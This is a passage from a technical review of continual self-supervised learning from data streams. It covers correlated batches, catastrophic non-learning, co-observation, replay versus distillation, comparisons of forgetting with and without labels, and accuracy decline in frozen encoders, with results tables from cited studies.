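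The Kinetics results suggest that variety within each batch isn't enough either, and that the range of material from which successive batches are drawn also matters. At 64 frames per clip, the buffer holds frames from about 1,000 clips. A random batch of 256 frames would come from more than 200 of them, but accuracy rose by less than two points. At 16 frames per clip, the same buffer holds frames from about 4,000 clips, and accuracy recovered completely. A buffer of the same size that discards near-duplicates, and so covers a longer stretch of the stream, reached 30.6% on the harder version.

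A loss without negatives can still suffer on a stream because many such losses use batch statistics to keep the encoder from giving every image the same vector. Suppose one feature distinguishes kitchens from streets, and the loss requires every feature to vary within the batch. If all the images show one kitchen, the feature is nearly constant, so the loss penalises it and training pushes it to vary with something else, even though it was useful for the stream as a whole.

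Recent work confirms that small batches distort these statistics. *Dataset-Level Regularization for Joint-Embedding Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) compares gradients from small batches with the gradient for the whole dataset, and reports that small batches can change the direction of the anti-collapse term and even produce gradients that oppose the full objective. For two widely used losses, Barlow Twins and VICReg, *Spectral Ghost in Representation Learning* (2026) derives a bias in the expected batch loss that shrinks only in proportion to $1/B$, where $B$ is the batch size. Almpanakis and Kreshuk (2026), in *IConE*, note that small batches often contain no examples of rare classes, so the network gets no gradient for telling those classes apart. These results concern small batches in general, not video. A batch of near-identical frames probably behaves like a much smaller one, because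 it contains so few independent images.

This explanation only partly covers SimSiam, because its loss treats each image separately. The images still interact inside the encoder, where normalisation layers rescale features using their average and spread over the batch. Successive steps on one scene also push the weights in similar directions, with no other scene to balance them.

For their third problem, Purushwalkam and colleagues divided 14 million ImageNet images into four groups of related classes and moved smoothly from one group to the next. In this test, the closest to ordinary forgetting, accuracy on earlier groups fell after training on later ones, but by no more than about a tenth of its previous value. On the 64-frame Kinetics stream, accuracy was three quarters lower in the original order than in random order. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the encoder in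 the third test had already trained on Flickr photographs and so started with useful features. Even so, on these streams the similarity between consecutive images reduced accuracy far more than a change of subject did.

### Catastrophic non-learning

Near-identical frames are an extreme case of a more general problem. Taylor, Patil and Dovrolis (2025) studied biases that last only for one batch or a short stretch of the stream in *Before Forgetting, There's Learning*. They found that such biases can severely impair learning even if every class or scene appears equally often over the whole stream, and they call this failure catastrophic non-learning. They compared several methods on streams built from ImageNet and from Places365, a large collection of photographs of places.

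With the contrastive loss InfoNCE, a balanced stream can fail to teach a feature. An encoder that recognises only which scene an image comes from gives the same score to every candidate from the positive's scene and a score near zero to all others. If $m$ candidates in the batch, including the positive, come from that scene, the loss is $\log m$.

| Ten candidates in the batch | Loss if the encoder ignores the scene | Loss if it recognises the scene |
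|---|---|---|
| Ten different scenes | 2.3 | 0 |
| Five scenes, two images each | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| One scene | 2.3 | 2.3 |

When a batch contains only one scene, recognising that scene lowers the loss no further than guessing would. Training can lower the loss only through details that vary within the scene, such as the camera angle. Even if later batches show other scenes, learning to tell scenes apart doesn't reduce the loss unless a batch mixes them. An encoder trained this way scores badly on the scenes at the end of the stream, even though it hasn't forgotten anything.

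Forgetting builds up as the source of the data changes over long periods, whereas non-learning can come from a bias that lasts a few batches. Mixing samples across a short stretch of the stream may therefore fix non-learning without preventing the forgetting of classes that disappeared long ago. Taylor and colleagues found that an extra memory can solve either problem, but that the best criteria for choosing what to store for one conflict with the best criteria for the other.

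Suppose a memory has room for 1,000 samples and the stream has delivered 100,000. If the memory keeps the latest 1,000, it has plenty of current data to mix together but nothing older. If it instead keeps a uniform sample of the whole stream, it covers the past evenly but contains on average only ten of the latest 1,000 samples, which is too few to make varied batches of current data.

The two purposes also require different rates of replacement. Old samples must stay in memory for a long time for the network to keep training on them, but if the memory is small and changes slowly, the network can overfit to the particular images stored. In the one-million-image Flickr test, where the network drew 200 batches from memory for each new batch, accuracy was 30.5% with a buffer of 16,000 images and 38.8% with one of 256,000. Purushwalkam and colleagues attribute the difference to overfitting.

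Taylor and colleagues therefore use two memories, with separate modules to counter non-learning and forgetting. *Rethinking Memory in Continual Learning* similarly separates a short-term memory, which holds recent data for immediate updates, from a long-term memory, which keeps a selected subset of past data for replay.

A very different comparison also provides evidence of failed learning. *RanDumb* transforms an image's raw pixels with a fixed random function, chosen before any data arrive, and trains only a linear classifier on the result, one sample at a time. This outperformed the features of continually trained deep networks on all the standard online benchmarks. Forgetting may have contributed to the networks' poor results, but their training had evidently not produced features more useful than a random transformation. Because the classifiers used labels, the comparison supports the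 general point about online training more than any particular explanation for label-free learning.

### Data that are never together

Even an encoder that learns well from every batch and forgets nothing may fall short of one trained on all the data at once. *Feature Forgetting in Continual Representation Learning* (2022) found a consistent gap between sequential and joint training on Split CIFAR-100, a similar split of small ImageNet pictures, and the video dataset Stream-51. The representations showed no catastrophic forgetting and improved during the sequence, but less efficiently than under joint training.

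Suppose colour is enough to tell two kinds of bird apart in the first half of a dataset, size is enough in the second half, and shape works in both. A network trained on one half at a time can use colour first and size later. Even if it remembered both shortcuts perfectly, it would not have learned to use shape, because it never needed to. Training on both halves together makes shape more useful than either shortcut.

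Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting, Plasticity, and Co-observation*, call the benefit of having different data available together the co-observation effect. Zhang and colleagues had already listed a related goal, cross-task consolidation, beside stability and plasticity, and noted that many label-free methods overlook it. To measure the effect separately from forgetting, Hess, Jha and colleagues compared four ways of training on data that arrive in parts:

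- In *naive sequential* training, one network trains on each part in turn, without access to earlier parts.
- The *ensemble* joins the features of copies of that network saved after each part, as in the earlier experiment by Hess, Verwimp and colleagues, so that nothing is forgotten.
- In *incremental joint* training, one network continues from stage to stage, but at each stage it trains on all the data received so far.
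- In *offline joint* training, a new network trains on the complete dataset from the start.

The gap between naive training and the ensemble measures forgetting. The ensemble and the incremental joint network both avoid forgetting, but only the joint network trains on different parts of the stream together. Hess, Jha and colleagues therefore attribute the gap between these two to co-observation. They attribute the remaining gap, between incremental and offline joint training, to a loss of plasticity, in which a network becomes less able to learn after repeated training.

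They first tested the idea on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The first task was to tell odd from even digits in clean images, and the second was to tell 0–4 from 5–9 in noisy images. The final test was to tell odd from even in noisy images. The ensemble did better than naive training, and incremental joint training did better still. The ensemble had features for telling odd from even and features that coped with noise, but it had learned the noise-tolerant features only for telling 0–4 from 5–9. Joint training produced features that could tell odd from even despite the noise. The experimenters designed this example to show the effect and used labels, so it establishes only that the effect can occur.

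In their main experiments, Hess, Jha and colleagues divided ImageNet-100 at random into four equal chunks, so every chunk had the same mixture of classes. They used two label-free methods. Barlow Twins compares two views of each image and trains each feature to agree across the views without duplicating any other feature. I-JEPA hides parts of an image and trains the network to predict the representation of the hidden parts from the visible ones. The table gives linear-probe accuracy after the fourth chunk.

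| Training | Barlow Twins | I-JEPA |
|---|---|---|
| Naive sequential | 69.25% | 53.83% |
| Ensemble | 71.25% | 59.82% |
| Ensemble, reduced to the size of one network | 71.53% | 58.83% |
| Incremental joint | 73.50% | 62.64% |
| Offline joint | 76.42% | 69.35% |

With naive training, I-JEPA's accuracy was 55.87% after the first chunk and ended two points lower, even though each new chunk came from the same distribution. With incremental joint training, accuracy rose by almost seven points over the same four stages. A network can therefore forget even when the distribution stays the same, because the earlier images are no longer in its training data.

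The ensemble has an advantage because its four copies produce four times as many features as one network. To control for this, Hess, Jha and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the features vary most, and kept only as many directions as one network has features. This narrowed the gap to incremental joint training from 2.25 to 1.97 points for Barlow Twins and widened it from 2.82 to 3.81 points for I-JEPA, so the size of the representation cannot explain the gap.

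Another objection is that the saved copies come from a network that was forgetting as it trained. Later copies could not build on everything the earlier ones had learned, so an ideal single learner might do better than the ensemble. Hess, Jha and colleagues tested this by building an ensemble from copies of networks trained with distillation, which preserves more old knowledge. The new ensemble was only marginally better with Barlow Twins and no better in supervised training. Both remained well below incremental joint training. The gap also persisted in supervised tests when they divided the data into 8 or 12 chunks.

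However, loss of plasticity accounts for the largest part of the total shortfall in this breakdown, not co-observation. For Barlow Twins, the 7.2-point gap between naive and offline training divides into 2.0 points for forgetting, 2.25 for co-observation and 2.9 for loss of plasticity. For I-JEPA, the 15.5-point gap divides into 6.0, 2.8 and 6.7. Some of the loss attributed to plasticity may simply reflect fewer passes through the newest chunk. Each of the four stages had the same number of training steps, enough for 400 passes through one chunk. The final stage of incremental joint training spread those steps over four chunks, so the network passed through the newest one only about 100 times, whereas offline training passed through every chunk 400 times.

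The 400 passes also limit what we can conclude about streams from the experiment. In naive training, they gave the network ample opportunity to overfit to one chunk, which may account for part of the co-observation gap. A learner that sees each sample once is less likely to overfit, but it also has far less time to find shared features. No one has yet measured the effect separately under those conditions.

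### Replay and distillation

Replay may reduce forgetting of old data, and it may also help through co-observation, by letting the network train on old and new data together. Hess, Jha and colleagues tested buffers that kept 1,250, 6,250 or 12,500 images from each earlier chunk of roughly 31,500. They drew batches at random from the stored images and the new chunk combined, so during the fourth stage old images made up about 11%, 37% or 54% of an average batch, compared with 75% in joint training.

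They also tested CaSSLe, a distillation method that runs a frozen earlier copy of the network only on current images, so the network never trains on old and new images together.

| Training | Barlow Twins | I-JEPA |
|---|---|---|
| Replay, 1,250 images per chunk | 69.68% | 54.79% |
| Replay, 6,250 images per chunk | 71.63% | 56.59% |
| Replay, 12,500 images per chunk | 72.59% | 60.21% |
| CaSSLe | 72.07% | not tested |
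| Ensemble, for comparison | 71.25% | 59.82% |
| Incremental joint, for comparison | 73.50% | 62.64% |

With Barlow Twins, the largest replay buffer closed more than half of the gap between the ensemble and incremental joint training. The number of updates was the same, so extra training cannot explain this. Hess, Jha and colleagues conclude that replay restores some of the benefit of co-observation, while distillation only prevents forgetting.

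The evidence for replay is reasonably good with Barlow Twins but weaker with I-JEPA, where only the largest buffer beat the ensemble. Its lead was 0.4 points, less than the standard error of about one point. Small buffers helped little with either method, so a few stored samples do not recreate the conditions of joint training.

The claim about distillation is less secure. CaSSLe finished 0.8 points above the ensemble, or 0.5 above its reduced version, and above the middle replay buffer. A method without old images should not have passed the ensemble if the ensemble represented the most that retention alone can achieve. Either distillation helps the network build on old features as it learns, or the ensemble is somewhat less accurate than an ideal learner that never forgets. In supervised training, the corresponding distillation method ended at 79.93%, slightly below the ensemble's 80.55%,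 which fits the original conclusion better. Distillation cannot put old and new images in the same batch, but these results do not show exactly how much this lowers accuracy.

### Which comparison identifies which cause

An experimenter who can record a stream and rerun training on it can separate most of these causes by changing one condition at a time.

| Comparison | Result to look for | Likely cause |
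|---|---|---|
| Trained encoder and untrained encoder, tested on recent data | Almost no difference | Failure to learn |
| One shuffled pass and many shuffled passes | Many passes score much higher | Too few updates |
| Original order and order shuffled within short stretches | Local shuffling raises accuracy | Correlated or briefly biased batches |
| Final encoder and ensemble of saved copies | Ensemble scores higher | Forgetting |
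| Ensemble and incremental joint training | Joint training scores higher | Missing co-observation |
| Incremental and offline joint training | Offline training scores higher | Loss of plasticity, or fewer passes over late data |

The tests for learning should come first, because an encoder that has learned almost nothing would show a small gap in the ensemble test, which could be mistaken for a good result. Both networks in a comparison should receive the same number of updates, because otherwise too little training can look like any of the other problems. The exception is the comparison of one pass with many.

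For local shuffling, the shuffled stretches should be longer than the suspected bias lasts but much shorter than a task, so that the long-term order stays the same. If accuracy recovers, a second test can show whether near-duplicate frames or a broader bias caused the loss. The experimenter returns to the original order but replaces each run of similar frames with different pictures of the same kind of object or place. If accuracy stays high, the near-duplicates were the problem, but if it falls again, the batches are still too uniform in subject.

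The per-task accuracy table cannot replace the ensemble test because, as *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) points out, performance on an old task reflects both what the network learns about that task from later data and what it loses through the updates.

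## Does learning without labels forget less than learning with them?

Most of the forgetting measured so far was in networks trained with labels. Two early comparisons found much less forgetting in networks trained without labels, and the survey by Masip and colleagues describes this as a recurring finding. Later work found that one small change to the supervised network removed most of the difference.

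### Where the claim comes from

Hu, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *How Well Does Self-Supervised Pre-Training Perform with Streaming Data?*, divided ImageNet's 1.28 million training images into four chunks and trained networks on each chunk in turn for 200 epochs. Some networks used labels, and others used MoCo-v2, a contrastive method that avoids the need for huge batches by taking its negatives from a queue of 65,536 recent features.

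The four chunks either had the same mixture of classes, held 250 random classes each, or held 250 classes each, chosen to differ as much as possible in subject from the classes in other chunks. The table gives two results in percentage points. The shortfall is how far the network falls below one trained on all four chunks together, measured with linear probes on 12 other image datasets. The change is how much kNN accuracy on a chunk has changed, on average, since the network trained on it.

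| Chunks | Shortfall, with labels | Shortfall, without | Change on old chunks, with labels | Change on old chunks, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same mixture | 4.8 | 1.0 | −9.5 | +3.6 |
| Random classes | 10.7 | 1.1 | −20.6 | −5.2 |
| Dissimilar classes | 15.8 | 4.6 | −40.4 | −13.2 |

Hu and colleagues concluded that training on all the data together may be unnecessary for self-supervised learning. Replay combined with a penalty on changing important weights cut the shortfall on the dissimilar chunks from 4.6 to 2.1 points.

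The shortfall on identically mixed chunks can be much larger than one point. In the ImageNet-100 experiments of Hess, Jha and colleagues, it was 7.2 points for Barlow Twins and 15.5 for I-JEPA. Their chunks were a tenth of the size, and their probes tested the training classes rather than other datasets. Chunk size may explain part of the difference, since Masip and colleagues report that small tasks make self-supervised training unstable.

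Madaan, Yoon and colleagues (2022) made a similar comparison on smaller benchmarks in *Representational Continuity for Unsupervised Continual Learning*, which also introduced LUMP, a method that blends old and new images. They used five tasks of two classes from CIFAR-10, and 20 tasks of five classes from each of CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. The table gives final kNN accuracy, with forgetting in brackets, for networks without any protection against forgetting.

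| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | 82.9% (14.3) | 61.1% (31.2) | 53.1% (33.2) |
| SimSiam | 90.1% (5.4) | 75.4% (10.2) | 71.1% (9.5) |
| Barlow Twins | 87.7% (4.1) | 72.0% (9.5) | 66.3% (8.9) |

When all the data were available together, the supervised network did better than SimSiam, reaching 93.9% on CIFAR-100 compared with 86.3%. Its features were therefore better to begin with, and it lost its lead only when the classes arrived in sequence.

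The two kinds of network trained differently, however. Supervised training ran for 50 epochs per task in batches of 32, and label-free training for 200 epochs in batches of 256. For a CIFAR-100 task of 2,500 images, that is about 3,900 updates with labels and 1,950 without, but the label-free network processed four times as many images, each in two views, and its crops varied more. Madaan and colleagues report that longer supervised training made the results worse, so extra epochs alone would not have closed the gap. Still, the comparison is between two training recipes that differ in more than their use of labels.

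### Adding a projector to supervised training

Ordinary supervised training, unlike SimCLR and most related methods, has no projection head (projector), so the classifier acts directly on the representation. In *Revisiting Supervision for Continual Representation Learning*, Marczak, Cygert and colleagues (2023) added a projector to the supervised network and discarded it before testing. They trained for 100 epochs per task with labels and 500 without. The table gives kNN accuracy at the end of each sequence.

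| Training | CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | CIFAR-100, 5 tasks | CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | ImageNet-100, 5 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | 59.8% | 45.3% | 23.1% | 40.4% |
| With labels and projector | 65.9% | 61.9% | 47.1% | 62.4% |
| Barlow Twins | 76.2% | 54.1% | 40.0% | 57.0% |
| SimCLR | 72.4% | 48.9% | 33.4% | 54.7% |

Ordinary supervised training did worst (first row), which confirms the earlier finding. With the projector, though, supervised training beat both label-free methods on three of the four sequences. The exception was CIFAR-10, perhaps because each task had only two classes, so its labels carried little information. On CIFAR-100 with five tasks, the supervised network with a projector stayed ahead even when 40% of the labels were wrong.

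Forgetting changed in the same way. When networks trained on CIFAR-10 and then on CIFAR-100, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 12.4 points with ordinary supervised training, 9.7 with Barlow Twins and 4.5 with labels and a projector. When the second dataset was SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, the drops were 64.1, 33.8 and 30.6 points. Much of the extra forgetting in ordinary supervised training therefore comes from attaching the classifier directly to the features one wants to keep, not from the labels themselves.

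### Do labels make features collapse?

A classification loss depends only on how well the network separates the classes of the current task. Once a network can tell cats from lorries, for example, it can lower the loss further by moving all the cats towards one point in feature space and all the lorries towards another, which is called neural collapse. In the extreme case, $C$ classes become $C$ points, which span at most $C-1$ directions around their average, so a five-class task would use at most four of the 512 directions in the encoder's output.

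Such features lose the differences between breeds of cat or kinds of lorry. If a later task depends on such differences, the network has to learn them from scratch, which changes weights that the old classes rely on. Self-supervised losses counteract the collapse. SimCLR trains the network to distinguish each cat from the other cats in the batch, and Barlow Twins trains it to produce features that vary without duplicating each other.

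Marczak and colleagues measured collapse by computing the covariance matrix of the 512 features on validation images. Its singular values give the variance along each independent direction, and they counted how many directions made up 95% of the total. After ordinary supervised training, most of the variance lay in roughly as many directions as there were classes. Barlow Twins and supervised training with a projector spread it over many more. As further tasks arrived, the number of directions usually fell with ordinary supervised training but rose consistently with the projector.

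This is fairly good evidence for the explanation, because the projector reduced both collapse and forgetting while the labels stayed the same. But the projector may also help in other ways. On CIFAR-100 with five tasks, accuracy was 46.7% with a purely linear projector, 57.3% with batch normalisation added, and 61.5% with the full projector. Most of the gain therefore came from batch normalisation, which does more to training than prevent collapse.

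### Do flatter minima protect old knowledge?

The other explanation is that self-supervised training may end in a region where the loss on earlier data has lower curvature, so the same weight change increases that loss less.

Supervised and self-supervised losses have different scales, so Hu and colleagues compared flatness through kNN accuracy. Let $a(\theta)$ be the accuracy with weights $\theta$. They searched for the most harmful weight change $z$ up to a given size and recorded the relative loss of accuracy:

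$$\max_{\|z\|\le\epsilon\|\theta\|}\frac{a(\theta)-a(\theta+z)}{a(\theta)}.$$

With $\epsilon=0.1$, the change could be up to a tenth as large as the weight vector itself.

| Chunks | Largest relative loss, with labels | Largest relative loss, without |
|---|---|---|
| Same mixture | 47% | 14% |
| Random classes | 21% | 8% |
| Dissimilar classes | 19% | 12% |

The self-supervised networks had flatter loss landscapes in every case, as expected if flatness reduces forgetting. But the difference in flatness was smallest on the dissimilar chunks, where the difference in forgetting was largest, so flatness alone cannot explain the pattern. The weights may have moved further on those chunks, or more along the few high-curvature directions that Peng and colleagues identified.

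The evidence that flat minima reduce forgetting is weaker than the evidence for collapse. Madaan and colleagues plotted the loss on the first CIFAR-100 task as they added random changes to the weights. Just after that task, the plots looked much alike with and without labels. The self-supervised loss landscape was clearly flatter only after all 20 tasks, but flatness could protect the first task only if it were present before the second began. Madaan and colleagues explain the later difference as damage that forgetting did to the supervised landscape, which would make flatness a result of low forgetting rather than its cause.

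### Is there simply less to lose?

Lower peak accuracy leaves a network fewer points to lose, but it does not explain why SimSiam forgot less than the supervised network in the results of Madaan and colleagues. The average peak accuracy over $T$ tasks equals final accuracy plus $\frac{T-1}{T}$ times forgetting. On CIFAR-10 this peak was about 94% for both networks, yet the supervised network lost 14.3 points and SimSiam only 5.4. On CIFAR-100 the peak was about 91% with labels and 85% with SimSiam.

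A self-supervised network may still lose less accuracy because each task improves it less. Suppose training on a task raises a supervised network's accuracy from 60% to 90%, and later tasks bring it back to 60%. A self-supervised network might rise from 78% to 84% and return to 78%. It loses 6 points instead of 30, but both networks have lost everything they learned from the task.

Hess, Verwimp and colleagues found something similar when they repeated their supervised experiments with Barlow Twins. Training on each task improved the features for its own classes only slightly, because the network had already learned much of what was useful from earlier tasks. By the end of the sequence, a network that had trained on a given task was on average hardly better at it than one that had skipped it. The forgotten features were still useful, since joining the features of copies saved after each task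 gave clearly better results than using the final network alone.

Marczak and colleagues ran a similar test with two datasets. A network trained with Barlow Twins on CIFAR-10 and then on CIFAR-100 scored 79.1% on CIFAR-10, while one trained only on CIFAR-100 scored 80.8%. The earlier training had left no measurable benefit, and the network still recognised CIFAR-10 images mainly because training on CIFAR-100 produces similar features. With labels, the earlier training raised the score by 1.9 points, or 4.3 with a projector.

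The same problem affects a common measure of stability, centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two networks arrange the same images in feature space. A value of 1 means the arrangements are the same apart from rotation and scale. Hu and colleagues found that self-supervised features stayed more similar to those of the first network in the sequence than supervised features did, and took this as a sign of less forgetting. But Marczak and colleagues found that similarity to the original CIFAR-10 network was 0.52 for the Barlow Twins network that was then trained on CIFAR-100, and 0.56 for one that was never trained on CIFAR-10. Self-supervised networks can evidently be similar even when one has retained nothing from the other.

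### Differences between self-supervised methods

Forgetting depends on the choice of loss as well as the presence of labels. In *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, Davari and colleagues tracked probe accuracy on the first of ten CIFAR-100 tasks. SimCLR's accuracy started below that of the supervised networks, dropped once when the second task arrived, and then stayed nearly flat. It also stayed flat over a sequence of 200 tasks. With supervised contrastive training, which pulls together the representations of images of the same class, accuracy dropped at first and then gradually improved. But in the experiments of Hess, Verwimp and colleagues, networks trained with this loss quickly forgot what they had learned from each new task, so its advantage is not consistent either.

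Among the label-free methods, Barlow Twins beat SimCLR on all four sequences compared by Marczak and colleagues. Madaan and colleagues found that Barlow Twins forgot slightly less than SimSiam but ended with lower accuracy, though they ran it with settings chosen for SimSiam. In experiments by Hess, Jha and colleagues, I-JEPA lost three times as many points to forgetting as Barlow Twins, but it also used a different network architecture, so the training objective may not be the only reason.

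BYOL, which trains a network to match the outputs of an EMA copy of itself, gave conflicting results. Hu and colleagues found that it had a much smaller shortfall than supervised training on their dissimilar ImageNet chunks. But Masip and colleagues report that in the CaSSLe experiments, BYOL was unstable when trained on successive tasks without protection against forgetting, while other methods were not. They conclude that no one has systematically explained why such methods respond differently, so a result for one self-supervised loss may not hold for another.

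All the methods that Marczak and colleagues tested on CIFAR-100 did worse with more tasks. Dividing the same images into 20 tasks instead of five lowered the final accuracy of Barlow Twins by 14 points and that of SimCLR by 15.5. Hu and colleagues found that MoCo-v2's shortfall on dissimilar chunks grew from 2.3 points after two chunks to 4.6 after four, and it grew further in a separate test with eight chunks. Good retention over a few large chunks is therefore weak evidence of good retention over a stream with hundreds of changes.

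### What carries over to a single pass?

In their comparisons, Hu, Madaan, Marczak and their colleagues all trained the networks for 50 to 500 epochs on each task. Both proposed explanations are less certain when training makes only a single pass through the data. Neural collapse develops when training continues after the network has separated the classes, and a supervised network may never get that far in one pass. The flatness argument applies only if the weights have settled near a minimum, which may not happen in one pass either. Ordinary supervised training could therefore lose part of its disadvantage, while self-supervised training, which usually needs more updates, could fail to learn good features at all.

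Davari and colleagues ran an online version of their CIFAR-100 test only with labels. At the end of the stream, a newly trained probe reached 39.8% accuracy on the first task, compared with 64.8% after the usual long training. Most of this difference probably comes from weaker learning, since the network's own classifier had reached 18.6% just after the first task, compared with 82.2% in the long version.

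Old classes can remain recognisable if the model learns similar features from later data, and this finding probably carries over to ordered video. It depends more on how much the old and new data have in common than on the number of epochs. The size of the self-supervised advantage and the conclusion that sequential training needs little protection against forgetting do not carry over in the same way. Both come from training on shuffled chunks, where MoCo-v2's queue holds tens of thousands of varied images. On ordered video the queue would fill with near-duplicates, and contrastive training performed poorly on the city walks recorded for *I Have a Stream*.

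## Why does a frozen pretrained network lose accuracy as the stream goes on?

Engineers can avoid both forgetting and failed learning on a stream by not training the encoder on it. They pretrain the encoder on a large shuffled dataset, freeze its weights and fit only a small classifier to its features. Researchers often use such a network as a baseline for methods that learn from the stream. A frozen encoder cannot forget, but its accuracy often falls as the stream goes on, much like that of a network that forgets.

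Because the encoder's weights are frozen, the drop in accuracy must come from a change elsewhere. The test may have become harder, the data may have drifted from the training data, or new classes may depend on features the encoder never learned. Only the last of these problems necessarily requires changing the encoder.

### More classes make the test harder

In most benchmarks the number of possible answers grows along the stream. Suppose that, for any test image, each wrong class has a 1% chance of scoring higher than the right one, independently of the other wrong classes. With $K$ classes, the right one has to beat $K-1$ rivals, so the accuracy is

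$$0.99^{K-1}.$$

This gives about 91% accuracy for 10 classes and 68% for 40, even though the encoder tells any two classes apart just as well as it did at the start.

Real declines are usually gentler, because some images are much easier than others. *Extrapolating Expected Accuracies for Large Multi-Class Problems* (Zheng, Achanta and Benjamini, 2017) derives a more general formula. For a given test image, let $U$ be the probability that a randomly drawn wrong class scores lower than the right one. If the classes are independent draws from one population, the chance of classifying that image correctly among $K$ classes is $U^{K-1}$, and the expected accuracy is the average over all images, $\mathbb{E}[U^{K-1}]$.

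In the simple model, $U$ is 0.99 for every image. If $U$ is instead 1 for 90% of the images and 0.9 for the rest, accuracy with two classes is still 99%, but the decline soon levels off.

| Number of classes | All images equally hard | One image in ten hard |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 99% |
| 10 | 91% | 94% |
| 20 | 83% | 91% |
| 40 | 68% | 90% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |

For a given two-class accuracy, the simple model gives the steepest decline the formula allows, because the average of $U^{K-1}$ is never lower than the average $U$ raised to the same power. *Predicting Classification Accuracy When Adding New Unobserved Classes* (2020) also notes that the decline varies between classifiers and datasets, so there is no standard correction for a published curve.

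The formula assumes that each class's score depends only on that class and its training examples. A nearest-class-mean classifier on frozen features meets this condition because it compares an image with the average features of each class. The kNN test and the usual linear probe do not meet it, but their accuracy also generally falls as the number of classes grows.

### Even a well-prepared encoder declines

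*Patch-Based Contrastive Learning and Memory Consolidation for Online Unsupervised Continual Learning* (Taylor, Vassiliades and Dovrolis, 2024), which introduced PCMC, the method with sleep phases, compared several frozen encoders on one stream. Ten of the stream's 40 ImageNet classes were available for offline training at the start, and the rest arrived two at a time. The tests covered all classes seen so far, with 100 labelled images and 100 test images per class.

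They compared PCMC with three encoders that never changed:

- an encoder trained without labels on the first ten classes only, intended as a lower bound
- an encoder trained beforehand on all 40 classes, intended as an upper bound
- a network trained with labels on the full 1,000-class ImageNet, tested with kNN and also intended as an upper bound.

Even the well-prepared encoders lost accuracy as the number of classes grew. The network trained on all of ImageNet had already learned every class in the stream, so neither forgetting nor unfamiliar classes can explain its decline. Taylor and colleagues attribute the decline to the greater complexity of the task. They add that PCMC's way of classifying images and the small number of labels make the test harder than an ordinary 40-class problem. But if the ImageNet network used kNN, as they describe, PCMC's classifier cannot explain that network's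 decline.

The shortage of labels is a more plausible reason. With 100 labelled images per class, the number of labelled images from wrong classes grows from 900 with ten classes to 3,900 with 40, while the right class still has only 100. If the right class varies a lot in appearance, 100 examples won't cover all of that variation, and each new class adds 100 images that might lie closer to the test image. More labels per class would cover more of the variation without any change to the encoder.

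A drop in PCMC's accuracy is therefore weak evidence of forgetting. The accuracy gap between PCMC and the encoder trained on all 40 classes is more informative, because both are evaluated on the same number of classes at each point. Taylor and colleagues found that this gap shrank as they gave PCMC more memory, but the supervised network stayed well ahead.

### When the classes stay the same but the pictures change

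A frozen network can also lose accuracy when the list of classes is fixed. In *The CLEAR Benchmark*, Lin, Shi and colleagues split 7.8 million Flickr photographs from 2004 to 2014 into 11 equal periods by upload date. They trained a MoCo-v2 encoder on about 700,000 unlabelled photographs from the earliest period and then froze it. For each of the ten later periods, they collected 300 labelled images per class, using the same 11 classes each time. Ten classes were subjects whose appearance changes over time, such as computers, cameras and dresses, and the eleventh was background.

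A linear classifier trained on the first labelled period scored 90% on new images from that period but only 82% on images from the last one. Little of this loss seems to come from the encoder. When Lin and colleagues kept the encoder fixed and repeatedly updated the linear layer on stored recent images, accuracy on the current period averaged 91.6% over the ten periods. The same classifiers averaged 91.7% on earlier periods, 90.5% one period ahead and 88.5% over all later periods. An encoder trained only on the oldest photographs could still separate the classes in newer ones if the classifier had recent labels.

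The size of the accuracy loss depends on how the dataset was built. The dataset covers subjects that change, which probably makes the loss larger than usual. But its candidate images were found with CLIP, an OpenAI network that matches pictures with text, and only those that best matched a description of the class were kept. This favours typical examples and may hide some of the change.

*Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) found larger losses over a longer period, using 37,921 American school portraits from 1905 to 2013. Holzinger and Colletti trained linear classifiers on nine frozen vision encoders to predict the sex recorded for each pupil. They used all portraits up to a given date for training and later ones for testing. Accuracy was 7.9 to 10.4 points lower on later years than on the period at the end of the training data. Convolutional networks trained directly on the portraits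 lost up to 13.9 points, though they started higher, at around 93%.

The loss more likely comes from the classifiers than from the encoders. The encoders in this comparison were mostly trained on large modern image collections, so portraits from the 1980s were not newer than their training data. But hairstyles and clothing that indicated a pupil's sex in one decade could be misleading in another, and retraining the encoder would not necessarily fix that.

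### Images and captions from after the training date

In *TiC-CLIP*, Garg, Farajtabar and colleagues (2023) tested models that need no new classifier. They attached dates to 12.7 billion image-caption pairs collected by web crawls between 2014 and 2022. In their main test, a model must find the right caption for an image, or the right image for a caption.

OpenAI's CLIP models were trained on data up to 2020. On image-caption pairs from 2021 and 2022, they scored about 8% lower than newer open-source versions of CLIP, and the gap was wider for captions that mentioned COVID-19. On pairs from Flickr, the old and new models held up about equally well. In recognising ImageNet categories in timestamped web images, the older models were only about 1% behind overall, but about 4% behind on motor vehicles. OpenAI's models looked slightly more robust on standard benchmarks, so those benchmarks did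 not reveal the problem.

The newer models also differed in where their training data came from, so the date is not the only possible explanation. Garg and colleagues therefore trained their own models on data that arrived in seven yearly steps from 2016 to 2022, with the earliest years merged into the first step. The table shows their results at the second-largest of three scales. Compute is relative to the methods that used the least, ImageNet accuracy is for the final model, and the other scores are for retrieval.

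| Training at each step | Compute | Earlier years | Current year | Later years | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 1 | 52.6% | 58.4% | 41.1% | 44.7% |
| New data only, then averaging weights with the earlier model | 1 | 55.2% | 57.5% | 40.9% | 45.8% |
| New data and a limited sample of old data | 1 | 60.9% | 58.2% | 41.4% | 47.7% |
| New data and all old data | 1 | 62.1% | 57.3% | 41.2% | 48.9% |
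| New data and all old data, trained for longer | 1.5 | 63.0% | 57.8% | 41.2% | 53.0% |
| Retraining from scratch on all data | 4 | 64.3% | 58.6% | 41.8% | 53.6% |

Continued training with replay came within about two points of retraining from scratch on every retrieval measure, using a quarter of the compute. Coming close on ImageNet took somewhat more training, but retraining from scratch still took about 2.7 times as much. Without replay, the model did just as well on the current year but much worse on earlier years.

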